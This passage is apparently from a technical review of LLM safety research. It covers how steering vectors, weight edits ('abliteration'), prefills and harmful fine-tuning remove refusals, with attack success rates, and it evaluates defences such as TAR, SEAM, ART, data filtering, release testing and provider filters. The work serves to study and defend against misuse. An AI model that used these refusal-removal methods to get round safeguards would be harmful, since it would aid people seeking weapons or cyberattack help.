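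Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the token probabilities of the original and steered models along a set of harmful answers and found that the gap was largest at the start and quickly settled. A compliance vector makes a helpful opening more likely, and a JSON vector does the same for a bracket. Both make words such as "Sorry" less likely. The model then tends to continue what it has begun, as it does after a prefill, except that here it has generated the opening itself.

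The other explanation concerns the margin between harmful and harmless requests inside the model. Suppose a model refuses when a harmfulness score, w·h, is above some threshold, where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations. With steering, the score becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

If w·v is negative, every score falls by the same amount. Harmful requests still score as far above harmless ones at that block, but they are closer to the threshold, and some drop below it. The same shift would make the model refuse fewer harmless requests, which was the compliance vector's purpose.

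To look for such a shift, the researchers drew a two-dimensional map of Llama 3 8B's activations and marked a boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests across the boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues treat the map only as an illustration. The two vectors moved almost equal shares of requests across the boundary, but according to the language model judge, one cut this model's refusals by 56 points and the other by 3. The internal shift may contribute to the drop in refusals, but it can't explain the difference between the vectors.

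As a possible remedy, the researchers also built a new compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. In this comparison, undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3 8B succeeded 4% of the time without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. The model still refused only 1% of harmless requests. This was a preliminary test on one model, but it suggests that a developer can avoid much of the damage by including harmful requests when building the vector.

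### The safety audit

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for nine traits, including flattery, openness and self-awareness, on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They used 100 harmful requests, first as written and then with either of two simple prompt attacks.

Their most extreme result came from Qwen2.5 14B, which gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests without steering, 42% with the self-awareness vector, and 80% with the vector and a prompt attack together. Steering alone typically changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. On this model, the average change over all vectors and strengths was 3.3 points with steering alone and 20.6 points with one of the prompt attacks added. A provider that tests a steered model only with plain requests could therefore miss most of the risk.

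Some vectors made the models safer, but it was hard to tell which ones from their names. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems sounds risky but lowered the success rate. Steering against LGBTQ rights also lowered it, but made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did predict the effect. Vectors pointing partly against refusal raised the success rate, and those pointing partly toward refusal lowered it. Under one of the prompt attacks, this similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors on the five larger models, but only 2% on the smallest. Each model had only nine vectors, so these percentages are uncertain.

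### A numerical example of overlap

A hypothetical model has only two activations, signals A and B, written as the pair (A, B). The model takes a certain action when B is above 3. A developer wants to raise A and has a steering vector v = (4, −3).

Suppose a request produces the activations (1, 5). B is 5, so the model takes the action. Steering at full strength gives

(1, 5) + (4, −3) = (5, 2).

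A has risen as intended, but B has fallen to 2 and the model no longer takes the action. At half strength the result is (3, 3.5), and the model still takes the action, but only narrowly. The vector has a length of 5 and a component of −3 along B's direction, so the cosine similarity between the two is −3/5, or −0.6.

The developer can remove the overlap. If r is a vector of length 1 pointing along B, here (0, 1), the corrected vector is

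v′ = v − (v·r)r = (4, −3) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 0).

Steering now gives (5, 5), which raises A and leaves B alone.

The correction works perfectly only if r is the right direction. If the action instead depends on a mixture of the two numbers, along the direction (−0.6, 0.8), the original vector lowers that mixture by 4.8 and the corrected one lowers it by 2.4. The correction then removes only half the damage.

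### Removing the overlap with refusal

Li and colleagues applied this correction to their steering vectors, using the standard refusal direction as r. The correction typically reduced the average change in success rate by 15% to 25%, and by less on the smallest model. For Qwen2.5 14B under the stronger of the two prompt attacks, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The reduction is evidence that the overlap causes some of the harm, but most of the effect remained.

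The researchers give two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, as the later studies suggest, so that removing one leaves overlap with the others. Or later blocks of the model may turn a harmless-looking change into one that affects refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) supports the second possibility. In its experiments, a vector for a compliant persona suppressed refusals even though it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 on a Llama model and −0.28 on a Qwen model. The vector therefore can't be working simply by cancelling the refusal signal.

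Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got better results by searching for the direction to remove. Their method looks for a direction r that minimises

L_safety(r), subject to L_effect(r) ≤ ε_e and L_refusal(r) ≤ ε_f.

L_safety is high when the corrected vector makes refusal words less likely in answers to harmful requests. L_effect measures how much of the intended steering is lost, and L_refusal measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests. The limits ε_e and ε_f prevent the search from improving safety by losing too much of the intended steering or making the model refuse too many harmless requests.

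They tested three traits on three models, with undisguised requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which the search had not used. The table gives attack success rates averaged over these tests, with the worst case in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
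| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard direction did not reduce the worst case on Llama, but removing the learned one cut it from 51.2% to 8.3%. Li and Kasneci report that the vectors kept most of their intended effect. This suggests that a developer can often separate the useful part of a vector from the harmful part, but has to search for the harmful part on each model.

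### Testing a steered model

Tests of general ability are poor at detecting these problems. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined a technique that adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait. As the researchers increased the vector's strength, scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed, but refusals did, sometimes greatly.

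Steering often made the models safer. Fine-tuning on data full of made-up facts left Qwen2.5 7B with a 72.3% attack success rate, and steering at full strength against the tendency to make up facts lowered it to 4.4%. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5 14B, one safety test improved from 67% to 61%, a second did not change, and in a third the share of unsafe requests the model answered rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering improved safety, had no effect, or made it worse. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

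Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. The developer should test the model with and without the vector, include automated jailbreaks in the tests, and repeat the tests whenever the vector or its strength changes.

### Steering as a defence

A defender can use the same layer to restore good behaviour. J-Anchor, for example, brings back refusals after a prefill. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach for honesty and compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B standing instructions to be deceptive or dismissive, then steered it back.

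They compared three methods. The simplest adds a fixed vector to every token. The other two first measure ρ, the position of a token's activations along the honesty or compassion direction, and act only if it falls below a boundary m that separates good from bad examples. One of them moves the token to a set target on the good side. The other, the mirror method, adds

2α(m − ρ)

along the direction, so that with α = 1 a token slightly below the boundary moves slightly above it, and a token far below moves far above.

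The table gives scores out of 100 from a language model judge, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Method | Honesty | Compassion | MMLU, honesty vector | MMLU, compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no steering | 93 | 81 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Bad instructions, no steering | 24 | 25 | – | – |
| Bad instructions, fixed vector | 75 | 78 | about 69% | about 75% |
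| Bad instructions, set target | 77 | 75 | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Bad instructions, mirror | 62 | 71 | 78.9% | 82.1% |

(The researchers ran the MMLU tests separately, without the bad instructions.)

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour, but each had drawbacks. The mirror method did the least damage to the model's knowledge but also restored the least honesty. The set target did badly on MMLU with the honesty vector because ordinary exam questions fell on the wrong side of the boundary, so the method changed tokens that needed no correction. In long conversations, the fixed vector made the model repeat itself. The defender also has to find the best block for each new model. It was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through a Qwen model. None of the methods measurably slowed the model down.

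Steering can also repair some of the damage from fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on risky financial advice, which made it less honest and led it to give bad answers on unrelated subjects. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model, using the set target, raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4%, higher than before the fine-tuning. But 24.2% of its answers were still bad, down from 40.7%.

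Herbster and colleagues did not test whether their methods restore refusals. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed push towards refusal would be a poor defence, because at the strengths they report, their models refused most harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A defence needs a way to tell which requests to act on. J-Anchor does this by checking for harm before it intervenes.

### Who can steer a model

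Steering requires direct access to the activations, which an ordinary API doesn't give. Only the provider can steer a closed model, and its customers may not know that it does. If the steering weakens refusals, customers can still benefit from this, or exploit it, by sending prompts.

A company that hosts open-weight models could let customers steer them with their own vectors. Like a fine-tuning service, this would give customers a way to change behaviour beneath refusal training, but the host would have less to inspect. A filter or an auditor can read the text in a training file, whereas a steering vector is only a list of numbers. The host could measure the vector's overlap with the refusal direction, but this check can fail, as the nearly perpendicular persona vector shows. It would be safer to offer a fixed set of vectors that the host has already tested.

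Anyone who holds the weights can add any vector to the model's activations, or edit the weights to remove refusals permanently. A maliciously chosen vector can do broad damage. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors derived from unsafe training on a narrow subject can produce harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

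## Open-weight models and defences trained into the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only one part of the system that a provider runs. Input and output filters and the check that rejects prefills all run outside the weights, so the user can leave them out, even if the developer publishes a filter alongside the model. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts this with Anthropic, which screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down a customer's account. The developer of a downloaded model can do neither, because it doesn't receive the user's requests and the user doesn't need an account to run the model.

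Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. With a closed model, the provider can replace the flawed version for every customer.

The only protection left is what training has put into the weights. This includes ordinary refusals, but Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten examples can undo most of them. Researchers have therefore looked for protections that survive retraining, a property called tamper resistance.

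### TAR: training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which prepares a model for tampering by repeatedly attacking it during training. The paper assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for several hundred steps, but can't afford a significant share of the cost of training the model from scratch. An attacker with that much money could train an unprotected model instead. The threat model excludes jailbreaks.

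The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then copies the weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, and measures how safely the attacked copy behaves. The developer uses the result to adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. The main experiments repeated this cycle of attack and adjustment 750 times. Booster, a defence for fine-tuning services, works similarly but simulates only one harmful step.

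In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E_A[L_TR(A(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

A is a simulated attack, A(θ) is the weights after that attack, and E_A is the average over many attacks. L_TR is low if the model is still safe after the attack. L_retain is low if the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to their original values. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

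Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L_TR that rewards high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability over many tokens. This eventually held back the simulated attacker for the whole attack. When L_TR instead rewarded a high loss on the attacker's training data, models learned to produce an enormous loss in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss stayed low in later steps.

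The tests of TAR used Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. The scores after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps. Guessing would score 25%.

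| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had hidden but little of what TAR had hidden. TAR's protection was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning unlike those it had trained against. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

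Tamirisa and colleagues built a second version of TAR to protect refusals instead of hiding knowledge. It was much less effective than the first. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argued that earlier defences only make harmful fine-tuning harder, because each step still brings the model closer to what the attacker wants. They designed SEAM to make each harmful training step also reduce the model's general ability, while leaving the model easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes.

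Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by −ηg_a, where η is the size of the step. The loss on ordinary text then changes by about

−η(g_a · g_b).

Suppose g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. If they point in roughly opposite directions, g_a · g_b is negative, and a small step against g_a raises the loss on ordinary text. For example, in a model with only two weights, g_a might be (3, 1) and g_b might be (−2, 1). With a learning rate η of 0.1, the step lowers the harmful loss by about 1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.5.

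SEAM trains the model to have opposed gradients by minimising

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + αL_up(θ) + βL_sd(θ), where L_sd(θ) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖).

L_sd, the self-destructive part, is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. L_ul is low when the model gives harmful answers a low probability. Minimising it moves the model further from the attacker's goal, so an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up is low when the model gives a high probability to refusals of harmful requests. α and β set the relative importance of the parts. Minimising L_sd exactly would require working out how each gradient changes with every weight, which is impractical for a large model, so the method estimates this change by comparing the gradients at the current weights with those at slightly shifted ones.

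Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They report that mild attacks produced very little harmful behaviour and that strong attacks left the model effectively unusable. But an attacker whose copy collapses still has the original download and can try again with gentler training. The defence therefore works only if no intermediate setting removes the refusals without ruining the model.

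### Attacks without retraining

TAR and SEAM assume that the attacker will train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defences against two known methods that need no training. One edits the weights directly to remove refusals, building on the discovery of the refusal direction, and the other prefills the start of the model's response.

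The researchers applied the defences to small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For their main comparison they used Llama 3.1 8B and three public collections of harmful requests: BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. A language model trained as a judge classified each answer as harmful or harmless. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefill | Edited weights | Both |
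|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

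SEAM offered almost no protection against the edit on two of the three collections. Its defence depends on training steps, and the edit involved none. The edit did little damage to the model, whose accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 63.0% to 61.5%.

TAR did considerably better, especially on BeaverTails and HarmBench, but the model with TAR scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. Some of TAR's resistance may come from the model being less capable. TAR also made the model more likely to answer HarmBench requests when there was no attack.

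TAR's strength is hard to judge because its results vary within the paper. The main comparison gives a success rate of 33% for the edit on HarmBench, but a later table gives 77% for what the paper describes as the same search. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on BeaverTails, the rate was 83% instead of 26%. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, it was 76%.

Prefill alone had a modest effect, partly because Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening, whereas the large prefill study by Struppek and colleagues tried 115 per request. On a smaller Llama model with SEAM, however, adding the prefill to the edit raised the success rate from 41% to 80%.

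### The effect of keeping the best of 96 attempts

To calculate the edit's success rates, the researchers made 96 differently edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. This method is realistic for an attacker who has the weights and can try as many versions as they like, but it overstates how well any one version works.

With SEAM, a single version chosen at random succeeded on 4% of BeaverTails requests, hardly more than the 2% without an attack. With 20 random versions, the rate was 39%. An attacker can do better by testing the versions first. When Kuo and colleagues kept the ten that did best on a separate set of requests, the rate was 70%, close to the 73% for all 96. The best single version reached 58%.

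Choosing in advance helped less against TAR. The best single version succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests and the best ten on 15%, compared with 26% for the full search. The number of tries therefore explains more of the success rate against TAR than against SEAM, where the high rate comes mostly from a few very effective edits.

### ART and the knowledge left in the model

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration is a common term for editing out a model's refusals. ART applies TAR's idea to this different attack. At each training step, it edits the refusals out of a copy of the model and calculates how to change the weights so that the edited copy is less likely to give harmful answers. It then applies that change to the original model, while also training it to keep its ordinary abilities. Unlike TAR and SEAM, ART doesn't train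 the model on refusals, because Kuo and colleagues found that doing so made it refuse harmless requests more often.

On the Gemma model, ART lowered the edit's success rate on BeaverTails from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. ART also raised the undefended model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, compared the edit with fine-tuning.

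| Defence | Success rate of fine-tuning | Success rate of edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, and SEAM alone did almost nothing against either attack. Combining TAR with ART gave some protection against both, but the more successful attack still worked on two-thirds of requests. An attacker with the weights can choose whichever attack works best, so the higher number in each row matters more than the average.

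TAR and SEAM each protected against one route to a harmful answer. As Kuo and colleagues point out, the harmful knowledge is still in the model, so a defence that blocks only fine-tuning leaves it available to anyone who finds another way past the refusals. This criticism applies most directly to the refusal version of TAR, the only version they tested. The version that suppresses knowledge of weapons had done much better in the original experiments.

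### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list and approved any document containing fewer than two. This took very little computation and cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove, using less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training.

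The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The researchers tested the models' knowledge of biological threats with the biology questions from WMDP, but first had to remove those that a model could answer by clever guessing. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

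O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the other defences but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. This is probably because a filtered model has little hidden knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to collect the material and teach it to the model.

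The resistance is strong compared with that of other defences but modest in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training, and the attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. A well-organised group could do this if it had the right texts.

### Later tests of filtering

Removing whole documents is a crude method, because a useful article may contain only a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the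 fraction was about 1/30.

Retraining the token-filtered model to match an unfiltered one took 13 times as many tokens as retraining a model treated with RMU, while the document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as many. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to know about a subject to refuse questions on it. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered other questions normally. The document-filtered model had trouble telling medical questions from others.

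*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a second measure to document filtering. After every 50 steps of normal training, the method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker would need to train the model on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model does.

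| Number of weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

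For the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 and hardly affected general text. The advantage was smaller on medical exam questions. With enough fine-tuning, the suppressed model did no worse on them than a model with token filtering.

These counts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they measure something different. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when the model predicts medical articles as well as a small, lightly trained, unfiltered model does. *Deep Ignorance* tested larger models on expert questions. A developer can use either study to compare defences, but neither gives a token count at which a different model would be safe.

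Filtering also works, with a similar limit, on models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models lost more ability. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, though it took more computation for larger models.

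### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary that contained the answer. A user could supply such text by pasting it in or connecting the model to a search engine.

The researchers partly fixed this with circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Models trained this way resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning easily undoes circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

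How much this matters depends on what the attacker still needs. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to repeat its contents. A model could still help by explaining the paper or combining it with others, but their multiple-choice questions did not measure that kind of help.

Filtering is also poorly suited to abilities that a model gains through practice. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it work on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Removing hacking documents from the training text would not have removed what the model learned from those tasks.

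### The case for open weights

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weights private, but society loses the benefits of publishing them. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so confidential records never leave the building. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists data privacy, lower costs and greater control as the reasons organisations are adopting these models. A company with its own copy also doesn't depend on a provider's later decisions, such as OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service.

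Open weights also support safety research. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the models' activations to find the refusal direction, and Kwon needed it to trace how a prefill defeats refusal. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could attack and study them. With closed models, outsiders have to rely largely on what the provider tells them.

The broadest argument for open models is that, without them, a few companies could control the most capable systems and decide who may use them and for what. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing "mass concentration of power" the clearest reason to have open models.

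Nearly every open-weight model offers these benefits, but the most serious risks come from the few capable enough to help with a weapon or a major cyberattack. This is a good reason to judge each model separately before publishing it.

### Testing gpt-oss before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so the decision whether to publish them is the last safeguard fully under the developer's control. OpenAI treated it this way in August 2025, before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers had usually tested whether the release version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, and measured what the model could then do for them.

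The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used expert material and included teaching the model to make better use of a web browser. The cybersecurity training used hacking competition problems. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

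OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions behind the tests. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

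The answer to the first question was no. After the malicious training, the model still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the High level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

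On the second question, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The trained version was generally the strongest of the open models, and in SecureBio's tests it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

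This test is much more informative than counting refusals, especially since Struppek and colleagues later found that prefills could overcome gpt-oss-120b's refusals on nearly every request. However, the researchers gave the malicious training only to their own model, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with rival models. They therefore overstated how much gpt-oss added to attackers' capabilities, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. The biology tests also mostly used harmless substitutes for the real task.

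OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology collections by about half, but the effect is unclear. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose training data did not have the same cuts, and found that the two were about equally capable in biology. Halving some collections is much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so this result is weak evidence of what a stricter filter would do.

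Comparison with existing models has a further weakness as a general rule, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. A long series of models could add a great deal in total, even if each added only a little to what was already available. The question about the High level avoids this problem because its threshold is fixed.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. One of the two was GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated the model's cybersecurity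 skills level with those of a Claude model released four months before it.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. During that time, selected security companies could use the model in a controlled environment while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then released the weights publicly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

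Two weeks of early access gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws, but most organisations take longer to update their systems. A commentary in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on improving cybersecurity. Better cybersecurity would help whatever happens to the models, but delaying criminals' access by even a few months can be valuable because it gives people more time to make those improvements.

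People who want a model without refusals usually don't have to remove the refusals themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, reported in November that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Many more were still there in November. The figure counts uploads, so it doesn't show how many people use the models or what for. The uploads include versions of highly capable models. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts, and that with its safety restrictions removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

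Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It doesn't clearly cover a model that has only had its refusals removed, since people may want one for other reasons. One developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". Enforcement has been uneven. In early October, the platform took down a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but other models marketed for the same purpose remained. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about the difference.

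Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. A platform that took these models down would therefore mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to make their own.

Sharing also makes tamper resistance less useful. TAR, SEAM and data filtering all aim to make harmful behaviour harder to restore, and researchers measure how much effort a single attacker needs to restore it. If one person succeeds and uploads the modified model, everyone else only has to download it.

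## Filters and probes run by the provider

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards that still work when the model doesn't refuse. A customer may weaken the model's refusals by fine-tuning it or writing the start of its answer, but the request and the answer still pass through the provider's software, which can monitor both. GovAI's 2026 survey *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* groups this monitoring with access controls and separates both from measures that shape the model during training.

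### How filters and probes reach a decision

When an input filter is a language model, developers can use a template to ask it whether a request is harmful, and take the probability of a "yes" as the score. The provider blocks requests that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also turns away more honest users. The filter classifies each request without access to the model's answer, which is difficult when the request could lead to either a harmless answer or a dangerous one.

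An output filter would be most accurate if it read the whole answer before judging it, but chatbot users expect to see the words as the model writes them. A streaming filter therefore scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops it once the score crosses a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared. A filter also misses token probabilities if it reads only text, and patterns spread across many conversations if it judges each one separately.

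The simplest kind of probe takes the model's activations at token t, written h_t, and calculates

s_t = σ(w·h_t + b),

where w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Kwon's probe did this once, at the end of the request, but a provider can run a probe at every token of the answer as well. If the activations don't distinguish a dangerous text from a harmless one, the probe can't either.

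### Training filters from written rules

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of its filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the filters should allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications but prohibit help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

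The researchers used these rules to generate training data. A language model with no refusal training wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and reworked them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invented new attacks. The researchers added many ordinary requests and fine-tuned versions of Claude on the whole collection. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without collecting them by hand.

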